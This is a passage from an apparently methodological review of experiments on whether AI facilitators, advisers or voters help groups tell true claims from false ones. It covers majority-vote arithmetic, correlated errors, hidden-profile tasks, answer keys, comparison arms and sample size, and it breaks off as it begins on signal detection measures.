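# Whether AI interventions improve group accuracy in telling true from false claims

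## How groups judge claims, and what an AI could change

Juries, hiring committees, editorial desks and panels of fact-checkers all have to decide as groups whether something is true. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have long studied how well groups do this, mostly by comparing them with people who judge alone, or by comparing groups that talk with groups that only vote. A large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, can now chair the discussion, look things up for the group, argue against it or cast its own vote, and experimenters can test whether the group then gets more answers right.

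That check needs a few defined terms. A claim is a statement that the experimenter can establish as true or false. "The 1896 Olympics took place in Rome" is a false claim, because they took place in Athens. "Britain should lower the voting age to 16" is not a claim in this sense. The answer key is the experimenter's record of which claims are true, fixed before anyone votes. The group verdict is the judgement a study attributes to the group, by majority vote, by unanimity or by averaging the members' answers. Agreement is the extent to which members give the same answer. Discrimination is how well a person or group separates true claims from false ones, regardless of their general readiness to believe things.

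### Agreement without accuracy

A group can reach full agreement without getting any better at telling true claims from false ones. Suppose five people vote on four claims, two true and two false. They then discuss the claims, and on each one the minority gives way to the majority. All five now agree on every claim, but the group's majority verdicts are the same as before.

| Claim | Answer key | "True" votes before talking | "True" votes after talking | Group verdict, before and after |
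|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | true (right) |
| B | true | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | false (wrong) |
| C | false | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | false (right) |
| D | false | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | true (wrong) |

After the talk, the group has four unanimous verdicts, up from none. Two verdicts and ten of the 20 individual votes were right before the talk, and the same numbers are right after it. The group calls half the true claims true and half the false claims true, so its discrimination is zero. On B and D, every member now agrees on the wrong answer.

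Average individual accuracy can rise through conformity alone. If the first majority in the example had been right on three of the four claims, and the dissenters had given way as before, the number of correct individual votes would have risen from 11 to 15 out of 20, while the group would still have been right on three claims. A study that reports only average individual accuracy therefore has not shown that the group learned anything.

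### The arithmetic of majority voting

The case for asking a group goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose five people vote, each is right with the same probability *p*, and whether one is right does not affect the chance that another is. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is C(5,*k*) × *p*^*k* × (1−*p*)^(5−*k*), where C(5,*k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of five. With *p* = 0.6, the chance of three correct votes is 34.6%, of four 25.9% and of five 7.8%. The majority is right in all three cases, so the group is correct 68% of the time, compared with 60% for any one member. A group of 101 such voters is correct about 98% of the time, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

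By the same calculation, majority voting makes a group less accurate than its members when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. Five voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 32% of the time, and a larger group does worse.

The weak assumption here is that voters judge independently, which secret ballots do not guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never influence one another still share other influences, such as the same misleading article, the same concepts or the same hot room. If one of them errs, the others are more likely to have erred on the same claim, and a vote cannot cancel these correlated errors.

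Suppose voters are right 60% of the time on average, but they all rely on the same evidence. On two thirds of claims that evidence points the right way, and each voter is right 80% of the time. On the remaining third it misleads, and each is right 20% of the time. A majority of five voters is then right on about 65% of claims, compared with 68% if the voters were independent. Adding people barely helps. With 101 voters the majority is right on about 67% of claims, while independent voters would reach 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result that, as a group grows very large, it is right about as often as the facts available to it point towards the truth.

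*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. This figure comes from the usual formula, *k*/(1 + (*k*−1)*r*), where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of any two, here 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole set.

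*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. These shared errors may not explain the whole gap, since weak models can lower the majority's accuracy even when errors are independent, and the best model can be identified only after the answers are scored. Using more accurate models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they agreed when both were wrong.

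### What talking does to the votes

Discussion can make group members better at judging claims. If one person knows that an animal swims and another knows that it flies, together they have a fair case that it is a duck. Even when everyone has the same facts, people can reason better together than alone, because someone notices a flaw in the argument.

Discussion can also make votes more alike without making anyone better informed. The effect on accuracy then depends on whose votes people adopt. If everyone joins the existing majority, the group's verdict doesn't change, as in the table above. If everyone follows one member, the group becomes as accurate as that member. For five people who are each right 60% of the time, group accuracy then falls from 68% to 60%. For five who are each right 40% of the time, it rises from 32% to 40%, because majority voting no longer magnifies their mistakes.

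Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, separated talking from voting in an experiment on this kind of task. In April 2019, they recruited 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh and showed them statements from a pool of 32, half true and half false. Sixteen were factual statements, mostly about policy, such as changes in unemployment or the public debt. The other sixteen were claims by politicians, with the fact-checking site PolitiFact as the answer key. Students first rated how likely each statement was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then voted in groups of five, with new groups for every statement, and each member earned a dollar if the majority was right. In some sessions, they could chat by free-form text for up to three minutes before voting, while in the others they voted in silence. Nobody learned the right answers until the voting was over.

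Overall, group verdicts were right 59.7% of the time with chat and 53.1% without it, but the direction of the effect differed between easy and hard statements. Burdea and Woon classed a statement as easy if more than 60% of students had leaned the right way at the start, and as hard if less than 40% had. A hard statement is therefore one that most students initially got wrong, not necessarily an obscure one.

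| Share correct | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual votes, no chat | 77% | 52% | 33% |
| Individual votes, with chat | 81% | 57% | 44% |
| Group verdicts, no chat | 92% | 52% | 22% |
| Group verdicts, with chat | 83% | 56% | 44% |

Chat doubled the groups' accuracy on hard statements and lowered it on easy ones. In a regression that allowed for differences between statements and sessions, the effect of chat on group verdicts was 14 percentage points lower for easy statements than for medium ones and 17.5 points higher for hard ones. Both differences were statistically significant.

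With chat, individual votes on easy statements got slightly better, but group verdicts got worse. Condorcet's arithmetic helps explain this. If five independent voters are each right 77% of the time, their majority should be right about 92% of the time, which matches the groups without chat. At 81%, the majority should be right about 95% of the time, but the groups with chat managed 83%, barely better than their own members. Their votes had stopped being independent, and unanimous votes made up 65–70% of the total, compared with 15–20% without chat. On hard statements, the same calculation gives 39% for independent voters at the improved individual rate, against the 44% observed, so most of the gain there seems to come from better individual judgement. This is a rough calculation from averages, and Burdea and Woon do not make it themselves. They suggest that chat spreads doubt and pushes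 groups towards guessing, though they note that this fits the middle range of statements poorly.

Their evidence on who swayed the groups fits the idea that groups converge on the views of one or two members. A group was about 28 percentage points more likely to be right if its most talkative member had started on the correct side, and about 27 points more likely if its most confident member had. Each additional member who had started on the correct side added under five points. These are correlations within the chat sessions, since nobody assigned people to be talkative.

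Burdea and Woon also tracked how beliefs moved, with a model in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false"):

log-odds after = δ × log-odds before + λ_T × ("true" votes by others) + λ_F × ("false" votes by others)

Here δ is the weight a person keeps on the earlier belief, and the λs are how much each vote the person sees shifts that belief. In the silent groups, δ was 0.79 and the λs were +0.29 and −0.29. A shift of 0.29 moves someone from 50% to 57%, so students treated a fellow member's vote as if it were right 57% of the time. Even this modest trust was misplaced on hard statements, where votes were right only a third of the time. Seeing the votes on those statements lowered the average probability that students gave to the correct answer from 0.39 to 0.36. After chat, it rose to 0.43 instead.

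When groups could chat, the weight on the earlier belief fell to 0.57. The other members' initial leanings predicted belief changes in the silent groups but not in the groups that chatted. People picked up more from the conversation than how many members had leaned each way.

The transcripts vary a good deal. On the false statement that the number of unauthorised immigrants in the United States had risen since 2007, one group's entire chat consists of four members saying they thought it was true. Other groups traded facts and objections, especially on medium and hard statements. Groups in which a larger share of messages replied to earlier ones reached better verdicts on medium statements but worse ones on easy statements, perhaps because discussion is more likely to mislead than help people who already know the answer.

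With only 32 statements, the results may not generalise far. Burdea and Woon call the split by difficulty exploratory, because they could not know beforehand which statements would be hard. When they analysed politicians' claims and facts separately, the gain on hard items was significant only for politicians' claims and the loss on easy items only for facts, though the effects had the same direction in both sets. Results also varied widely between statements. After chatting, groups were 100% correct on the Olympics claim and 0% correct on a true claim about public support for background checks on gun buyers. This suggests that members' starting beliefs matter a great deal, and that a test using only easy claims, or only hard ones, could find either a gain or a loss.

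### Where discussion does better

Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. In the earlier work they review, experiments that only showed people the average answer of others found that diversity shrank, sometimes by enough to make the crowd less accurate. Experiments with real conversation tended to find that accuracy improved. In one, 5,180 people estimated quantities, talked for a minute in groups of five and then revised their estimates, and both individual and pooled answers improved. In another, on logic and mathematics problems, the majority was right in 3 of 12 groups before discussion and in all 12 after it.

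Their own test used 1,958 visitors to science fairs in 11 French towns, in groups averaging nearly 60. People thought in silence for five minutes and then talked with their neighbours for ten. On two reasoning puzzles, the number of groups with a correct majority rose from 2 of 13 to all 13. In one puzzle, Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at John, who is unmarried. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at John, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Correct answers rose from 12% to 84%.

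Anyone who solves a puzzle like that can prove the answer to the rest of the group on the spot, which isn't possible for most factual claims. The students wondering about immigration since 2007 had no such proof. Mercier and Claidière's two factual questions, both numerical, also lacked one, so the results were weaker. Asked how many lifts the Empire State Building has, all six groups moved their average closer to the truth. Asked how many goals were scored at the 2010 World Cup, individuals nearly halved their mean error, from 96 to 52, but the group averages did not improve consistently, with two moving closer and two moving away. As in the conformity trap, people had dropped their extreme guesses and converged on an average that was no better than before.

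Evidence on news stories is thinner. In *Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026), 111 students judged stories before and after either discussing them in a group or writing a reflection alone. Accuracy improved only for fake stories that groups had discussed. Carbone and colleagues report benefits even where some members were inaccurate, but call the evidence preliminary. Because the gain was confined to fake stories, it could also reflect response bias, meaning that discussion made people readier to call any story false. People already lean that way. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of 67 articles, found that participants judged false stories more accurately than true ones.

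So the favourable and unfavourable findings conflict less than they seem to. Discussion helps most when members can check one another's reasoning or when most of them start out wrong, and least when a majority vote without discussion would have been right.

### Four roles for an AI

An AI can facilitate the discussion without supplying the answer. It might draw out a quiet member, summarise, or ask someone what their claim is based on. If Burdea and Woon's groups went wrong by following the loudest member, facilitation directly targets that problem. It also suits hidden-profile tasks, in which each member holds only part of the information. But a facilitator that only gets members to agree faster could make an easy claim harder to judge.

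An AI can instead give the group evidence or a verdict. This adds information that nobody in the group had, but it also gives all the members a common source of error. If five independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they all adopt the verdict of an AI that is right 65% of the time, each member's accuracy rises by 5 points but the group's falls by 3. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the group's accuracy rises by 12 points, but the group is unanimously wrong on one claim in five.

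In a third role, the AI argues the other side to stop a group from settling too early. This could help groups that are heading for a wrong consensus. The risk is in easy cases, where groups in Burdea and Woon's results had little to gain from more argument.

Finally, the AI can vote without taking part in the human discussion. Its vote helps most if it errs on different claims from the people. The result also depends on how much weight its vote gets. If an AI that is right 80% of the time replaces one of five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. That is better than the five people but worse than the AI alone.

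### What success at agreement looks like

The best-known experiment with an AI mediator used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, typically in groups of five. Members never talk to one another directly. Each privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to privatise the National Health Service. One language model drafts many candidate group statements, a second predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses those rankings to simulate an election and returns the winning statement. Members then write critiques, and the system revises the statement.

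The AI mediator worked as designed. In 75 groups, one participant also served as a mediator and was offered a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Members chose the AI's statement over the person's 56% of the time. Tessler and colleagues also measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 5–0 split scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points over a session, and in the first of the three main cohorts the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in a comparison cohort where people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, so exposure to other views alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

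These results don't show whether the groups judged facts more accurately, because the questions were about policy and values and had no answer key. The experiment measured preference, endorsement, rated quality and agreement. Outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than the human mediators', but they were rating how a text came across. Tessler and colleagues state that the system does no fact-checking and that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. Their virtual citizens' assembly also left out the usual fact-finding and expert testimony. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later essay with several of the same contributors, lists trustworthy information among the things AI might add.

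Agreement may be a good goal for a question about the voting age, but it doesn't show whether a group has judged a factual claim correctly. If the groups had been judging whether unauthorised immigration to the United States had risen since 2007, a move from 3–2 to 5–0 would have scored 100 on the index whether the five members had settled on the right answer or the wrong one.

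## Choosing the claims, the comparison groups and the number of groups

Experimenters need claims with a reliable answer key so they can tell whether a group has agreed on the right answer or the wrong one. They also need comparison groups to tell whether the AI caused any difference in accuracy, and enough groups to detect a difference if there is one.

### Setting the answer key

For historical facts and official statistics, the answer key can come from published records. It is harder to establish one for politicians' claims. Burdea and Woon used only claims that PolitiFact had rated clearly true or false, and dropped those rated "mostly true", "half true" or "mostly false". They also left out Donald Trump's claims because his language is recognisable. They told students that the bonus for judging the politicians' claims depended on matching PolitiFact's verdict, so even students who distrusted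 the site knew what would count as correct.

Dropping ambiguous claims makes the key safer and the test narrower, since half-true claims are probably the ones that real groups argue about most.

Answer keys also go out of date. One of the statements Burdea and Woon showed students in April 2019 was that US unemployment had fallen by almost a percentage point since Trump took office in 2017. That matched the figures at the time, but a year later unemployment was above 14%, and anyone reusing the statement with the old key would have marked correct answers wrong. Each claim therefore needs a date and a source.

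Someone will probably dispute the answer key, so experimenters should set the rule for settling disputes before they collect data. One sensible rule is that two people check every claim separately beforehand, and any claim that later turns out to be ambiguous is removed from every arm of the experiment (an arm is one of the conditions to which groups are assigned). An experimenter who rechecks only the claims on which the AI-assisted groups did badly will make the AI look better than it is.

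### Why false claims alone are not enough

Many studies of misinformation show people only false claims and count how many they believe. As Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, this can't measure how well people tell true claims from false ones, because someone who believes few false claims may believe few claims of any kind.

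Suppose groups accept 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. An AI then makes them more suspicious of everything, so they accept only 45% of true claims and 25% of false ones. On a test with only false claims, their accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, although the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 20 points. In a news feed with nine true stories for every false one, the same change would lower overall accuracy from 60% to 48%.

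Guay and colleagues reanalysed seven studies and found cases where an intervention reduced belief in true content as much as in false content. They recommend testing interventions on a mix of true and false claims. An equal mix gives the same weight to believing a false claim and disbelieving a true one, so they also ask researchers to state in advance how much weight each error should get.

### Measuring difficulty beforehand

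In Burdea and Woon's study, discussion helped groups on hard claims and hurt them on easy ones, so the result of a test depends on its mix of hard and easy claims. Researchers can control that mix by first running a pilot in which other people from the same population judge the claims, each working alone. If only 20 people take part and 35% of them get a claim right, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell a hard claim from an easy one. With 100 people, it is about nine points.

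Using the same population matters because difficulty depends on who is judging. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked nine people to sort 60 articles into human-written and machine-written. The four who seldom or never used language models for writing flagged 56.7% of the machine-written articles and 51.7% of the human-written ones as machine-written, which is close to guessing. The five who often used them for writing flagged 92.7% and 4.0%. The sample is very small, but the gap is so wide that a single difficulty rating for these articles would mean little.

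Testing the items on an AI is a poor substitute for piloting them on people, because people may find different items difficult. For example, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, classed an article as easy if three language models all spotted its machine-written paragraph.

### The tasks in use

Experimenters have used several kinds of task to study group accuracy, and a gain on one doesn't imply a gain on another.

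| Task | What settles the answer | Can one member prove it to the rest? | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false statements | Records or a fact-checker | Rarely | Judging claims from partial knowledge |
| Hidden profile | A scoring rule applied to all the facts | Only after the facts come out | Sharing and using scattered information |
| Wason cards | Logic | Yes | Whether a sound argument wins |
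| Chess puzzles | A chess engine | Sometimes | Planning several steps ahead |
| Machine-written text | The experimenter's record of who wrote it | No | Picking up clues in the style |

Judging statements true or false is the only task here that directly measures whether a group can tell true claims about the world from false ones. Most experiments with AI facilitators have used hidden-profile tasks instead.

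*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the **hidden profile** design with an example in which three people choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing. Each person gets all four facts for B but only three of the seven for A.

| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
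| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A |

Without discussion, all three would vote for B. Talking could correct this, but the facts that matter are less likely to come up. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they hold, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. Stasser and Titus add that people also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer.

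In their experiment, students in groups of four chose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member had read everything, 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose A. When the good points about A were divided so that each member saw only two, 7 of 38 groups (18%) chose A. The students in these groups knew that others might have different information. Each of the seven groups that chose A had at least two members who had favoured A from the start.

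Sharing all the facts may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information and then a written discussion that included every fact. The participants still hardly ever found the best option. A hidden profile therefore tests how people weigh facts as well as whether they share them.

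Two of the main experiments with AI facilitators used quite different profiles. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) asked groups of five to pick one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. If each good fact counts as +1 and each bad one as −1, the best city scores 6 overall and the runner-up 2. But on each member's sheet, the runner-up scores 3 and the best city only 1 or 2, so all five start with the same wrong favourite.

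Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had groups of three choose among three job candidates and gave each member facts that favored a different candidate. One member should therefore start out favoring the correct candidate, and nobody starts in a majority. They also told participants that the correct candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so the final step was to count those ratings. The two experiments reached different results on accuracy, perhaps partly because their tasks differed.

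The answer key is less objective here than for true/false statements. Stasser and Titus use "best" to mean best supported by the available information, which isn't the same as correct. They had other students rate the candidates' attributes beforehand, and Alsobay and colleagues surveyed people on whether each fact counted for or against a city. A group may therefore lose a point for deciding that high humidity is no drawback, even though that isn't a factual error.

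A hidden profile also gives groups only facts that are true within the task, so success doesn't show that a group can reject a false claim.

In the classic Wason card puzzle, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces might be A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people pick the 4, but nothing on its back could break the rule.

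*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) collected 500 group conversations about this puzzle. Participants answered alone, discussed it in a text chat and then answered again. On average, they did better the second time. Researchers now often use the corpus to build and test discussion bots, partly because it records each person's answer from before the discussion.

It covers only one puzzle, and the results depend heavily on the scoring rule. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) rescored 100 of the conversations. Members' average accuracy improved in 41% of groups when an answer had to contain exactly the right cards, and in 77% when answers got partial credit for overlapping cards.

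**Chess puzzles.** *DeliChess* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to 24 chess positions, with 107 groups discussing three each. Players chose among five moves ranked by the chess engine Stockfish. On one of the paper's scales, the best move earns 1 point, the second-best 1/2 and the third-best 1/3, so a group can get credit for moving from a terrible answer to a decent one. Groups' average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552 after discussion. The score rose in 157 of the 321 discussions, stayed the same in 50 and fell in 114, so an average gain need not mean that most groups improved.

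With machine-written text, the experimenter knows for certain who wrote each passage, so nobody can dispute the correct answers. Lee and colleagues gave groups articles with three paragraphs, exactly one of them written by a machine. Because each group has to pick one paragraph, a general tendency to suspect machines doesn't affect its accuracy. Russell and colleagues asked for a verdict on each article, which lets them count false alarms as well as hits. They also paired every human article with a machine-written one of similar length under the same headline, so readers couldn't use the topic to tell them apart.

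The answer key stays correct, but a measured difficulty level may not hold for text from newer models. One of Russell and colleagues' five skilled readers identified at least 86.7% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as AI-written. The same reader identified 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a newer model at the time, and none when the experimenters had prompted o1-pro to sound more human. Lee and colleagues used text from GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, so their difficulty levels are a poor guide to the difficulty of text from current models.

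### What the AI can already answer

If an AI facilitator can solve an item, its questions may reveal the answer, and the experiment then measures what the AI knows. Researchers can find out which items the AI can solve by running it alone on every item several times, with the same model, instructions and search tools that the groups will get. They can also check the transcripts of the real sessions for leaked answers.

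For hidden profiles, the AI needs testing both with all the facts and with only one member's share. For *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 200 hidden profiles and kept only the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with partial facts. Guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time, so a score of 20% or less means that the partial facts mislead the agents. These thresholds apply to GPT-4.1, and a newer model would need a new check.

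Famous items such as the Wason puzzle need another test, because a model may have seen the answer many times in its training data. Shao had groups of AI agents replay the DeliData discussions of the puzzle, then replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle without changing the logic. With the model in its reasoning mode, the share of groups that agreed on the correct cards fell from 84.0% to 24.7%, and the share that agreed on wrong cards rose from 12.0% to 74.0%.

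That drop is consistent with memorisation but doesn't prove it. As Shao points out, the reworded rule is less natural, so it may also be harder. Researchers should therefore test people on the new wording too. If their accuracy falls about as much as the AI's, the rewording has probably made the puzzle harder for everyone.

An experimenter can change one detail of a true/false statement so that the answer flips. A model that accepts both "The 1896 Olympics took place in Athens" and the same sentence with "Rome" in place of "Athens" is responding to familiar wording. The experimenter can also use claims about events after the model's training data ends, provided the AI can't search the web. Invented material, such as Alsobay and colleagues' cities, avoids the problem of familiarity altogether.

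Participants can use their own AI. Alsobay and colleagues blocked copying from the information sheets, partly to stop people from pasting them into a chatbot. The block also kept participants from pasting a whole sheet into the group chat, which would have removed the need to choose what to share.

### What each comparison arm rules out

The basic comparison is between groups that discuss with the AI and groups that discuss without it. Adding groups that vote without discussion makes it possible to test whether discussing with the AI is better than not discussing. On Burdea and Woon's easy statements, chat lowered group accuracy from 92% to 83%. If an AI raised it to 88%, groups using the AI would be more accurate than groups that discussed without it, but less accurate than groups that didn't discuss.

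The arms should also involve similar amounts of time and work. Burdea and Woon's silent groups had time to judge all 32 statements, while the groups that chatted judged only 16, so any fatigue would have affected the two arms differently.

If the AI does help, any nudge might have helped as much. Alsobay and colleagues included a comparison condition in which people saw only a short written reminder, at the start of the discussion, that they may have different information and should share it. If the AI doesn't improve accuracy more than a fixed reminder like this, it isn't adding much.

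Another arm of their experiment had a human facilitator, to separate the benefits of facilitation from those of AI. The facilitator was a sixth participant from the same online pool, who received the same core instructions as the AI and no facts about the cities. The AI was therefore compared with an untrained volunteer. An AI that beats the volunteer may still do much worse than professional facilitators, who typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, according to Alsobay and colleagues.

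Córdova and colleagues did not include a comparison group with a human facilitator because, they reasoned, most groups have none and human facilitation is often too expensive or hard to arrange. That is reasonable if the question is whether to add an AI to a meeting that would otherwise have no facilitator. But it does not show whether a reminder, or a colleague with a checklist, would have worked as well as the AI.

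Another useful comparison is the AI alone, which needs no extra participants and shows whether the group is contributing anything. If an AI with the same information is right 90% of the time and the group with its help is right 75% of the time, anyone who only wants the correct answer should ask the AI. For a hidden profile, researchers should test the AI twice, once with all the facts and once with only those the group mentioned in its chat. A high score with all the facts and a low score with only the chat would mean that the group never shared the important facts.

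An arm of people who receive all the facts shows how much sharing information could improve accuracy. Li and colleagues tested people on three hand-made hidden profiles. Participants were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, while people who had every fact were right 60.4% of the time. Measured against 60.4% rather than 100%, discussion closed more than half of the gap that sharing information could close.

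Experiments that measure the same people before and after discussion also need an arm in which people reconsider their answers alone for the same length of time. Comparing the two arms would show how much of the improvement came from talking. The gains in DeliData and DeliChess include whatever participants would have gained from a second look at the puzzle. Lee and colleagues' groups likewise discussed the same 14 articles their members had already judged alone.

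### Private answers before and after

Asking everyone for a private answer before the discussion shows how the group would have voted without it. The experimenter can then see whether the group found an answer that nobody had given, kept a correct majority or abandoned one. The private answers can also be used to check the randomisation. In Burdea and Woon's experiment, average accuracy before the vote was 0.52 in both arms.

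Burdea and Woon used a payment rule that gives people a reason to answer honestly. The computer draws a random number, W, from 1 to 100 and compares it with the student's 0–100 rating, B. When B is at least W, the student wins a dollar if the statement is true. When B is lower, the student has a W% chance of winning a dollar.

Suppose someone believes a statement is 70% likely to be true but reports 90%. If W is 80, she gets a bet she thinks has a 70% chance of winning, when an honest report would have given her an 80% chance. Reporting too low a number can also leave her with a lower chance of winning, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

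A second private answer after the discussion shows whether members believe the group verdict or merely went along with it, but the way of asking can affect the result. Burdea and Woon's slider started at each student's earlier answer the second time, which may have made people look more stubborn than they were. Writing down a first answer may also make people defend it harder. Participants in every arm should therefore get the same questions at the same points.

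### How many groups

People who have just talked to one another don't provide independent evidence, so the experimenter should assign whole groups to arms at random and analyse them as groups. If the analysis uses individual answers, the correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of people in a group. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two members of one group are than two people from different groups. It is 0 if group membership makes no difference and 1 if members always give the same answer.

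With groups of five and ρ = 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so 1,000 people provide as much information as 1,000 / 2.6, or about 385, independent people. If every group is unanimous, they count as 200, the number of groups. Treating each person as independent makes results look far more certain than they are. A *p*-value of 0.012 calculated that way rises to about 0.12 after the correction.

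Group verdicts need no such correction if each group gives only one, but there are far fewer of them. Suppose 30% of groups are right without the AI and the experimenter wants to detect a rise to 40%. By convention, the test should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of groups needed in each arm is approximately

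*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. With 0.3 and 0.4, this is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or 353. Slightly different versions of the formula give up to 356, so roughly 355 groups per arm is a fair target. In groups of five, that is 1,775 people per arm and 3,550 for the simplest possible experiment. Each extra arm adds another 1,775.

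Existing experiments are much smaller. Alsobay and colleagues had about 70 groups per arm and Córdova and colleagues had 46. With a baseline of 30% correct, experiments of those sizes have 80% power to detect only gains of at least about 23 and 28 percentage points, respectively. Lee and colleagues had ten groups per arm. When experiments of this size find no significant effect on accuracy, a gain of ten points remains quite possible.

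Having each group judge several claims reduces the number of groups needed. If a group's verdicts on different claims have a correlation of 0.1, ten verdicts provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 5.3, independent ones, and the number of groups needed falls from 355 to about 67. This is a major practical advantage of true/false statements over hidden profiles, which usually produce one verdict per group.

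The claims are also a sample, however, and researchers usually want to draw conclusions about claims in general. The AI may help with some claims and hurt with others. If its effect varies between claims with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average effect over 16 claims has a standard error of at least 15 / √16, or 3.75 points, however many groups take part. With 64 claims, that minimum falls to about 1.9 points. Analysts account for this by treating claims as a random factor, as Burdea and Woon did, or by allowing for correlated errors among answers to the same headline and among answers from the same person, as Guay and colleagues recommend. In a group experiment, the analysis should allow for correlated errors within each group instead of each person.

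Choosing the number of groups takes more care when groups change members between claims. Each of Burdea and Woon's students sat in many groups, and each session had chat for all its groups or for none. The 1,168 group verdicts come from only 13 sessions, six silent and seven with chat. Burdea and Woon allow for differences between sessions, but 13 sessions are few for estimating those differences.

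### Dropouts, silent members and preregistration

In a hidden profile task, a group can lose an essential fact when one person leaves. Alsobay and colleagues therefore kept only groups in which every member finished the study and sent at least one message, and which sent at least ten messages in total. They recruited until each arm had at least 70 valid groups. They lost 15 groups in the arm with a human facilitator and seven in each of the other arms.

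Losing more groups from one arm than another partly undoes the randomisation, because the groups that remain may be the more diligent ones. The rule about messages causes a further problem when the AI is meant to get quiet people to speak. If the AI succeeds, its arm keeps groups that would otherwise have failed the rule, while similar groups are excluded from the other arms.

A simple check is to count every lost group as wrong and see whether the conclusion changes. If 21 of 70 valid groups are right in each of two arms, both arms score 30%. If one arm also lost 15 groups and the other lost seven, counting those groups as wrong lowers the scores to 24.7% and 27.3%. The gap of under three points is due entirely to the losses.

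Researchers also need a rule for counting members who stay but say nothing. In the DeliData groups that Shao studied, about a fifth of participants never posted a message. If each silent person's last recorded answer counts, 24% of the groups ended in full agreement, but if only people who posted count, 57% of the same groups did.

Choices like these should go into a preregistration, a dated public plan written before the data come in. It should list the claims and their correct answers, the rule for determining the group verdict, how dropouts and silent members will be handled, and one main outcome. Alsobay and colleagues preregistered the number of distinct facts that a group mentioned, and chose their sample size for 70% power to detect a difference of two facts. Whether the group picked the right city was an exploratory question, so the experiment wasn't designed to answer it. Researchers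 testing whether an AI makes groups more accurate should make accuracy the main outcome and use it to calculate how many groups they need.

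## Scoring whether a group tells true from false

The simplest score is the percentage of group verdicts that match the answer key. That isn't enough on its own, because an AI can change what a group believes without changing the percentage, or raise the percentage without making the group better at telling true claims from false ones.

### Hits, false alarms and the cut-off

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of true claims that a group calls true. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of false claims that it calls true. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes/no judgements, these two rates give a measure of discrimination and a measure of response bias.

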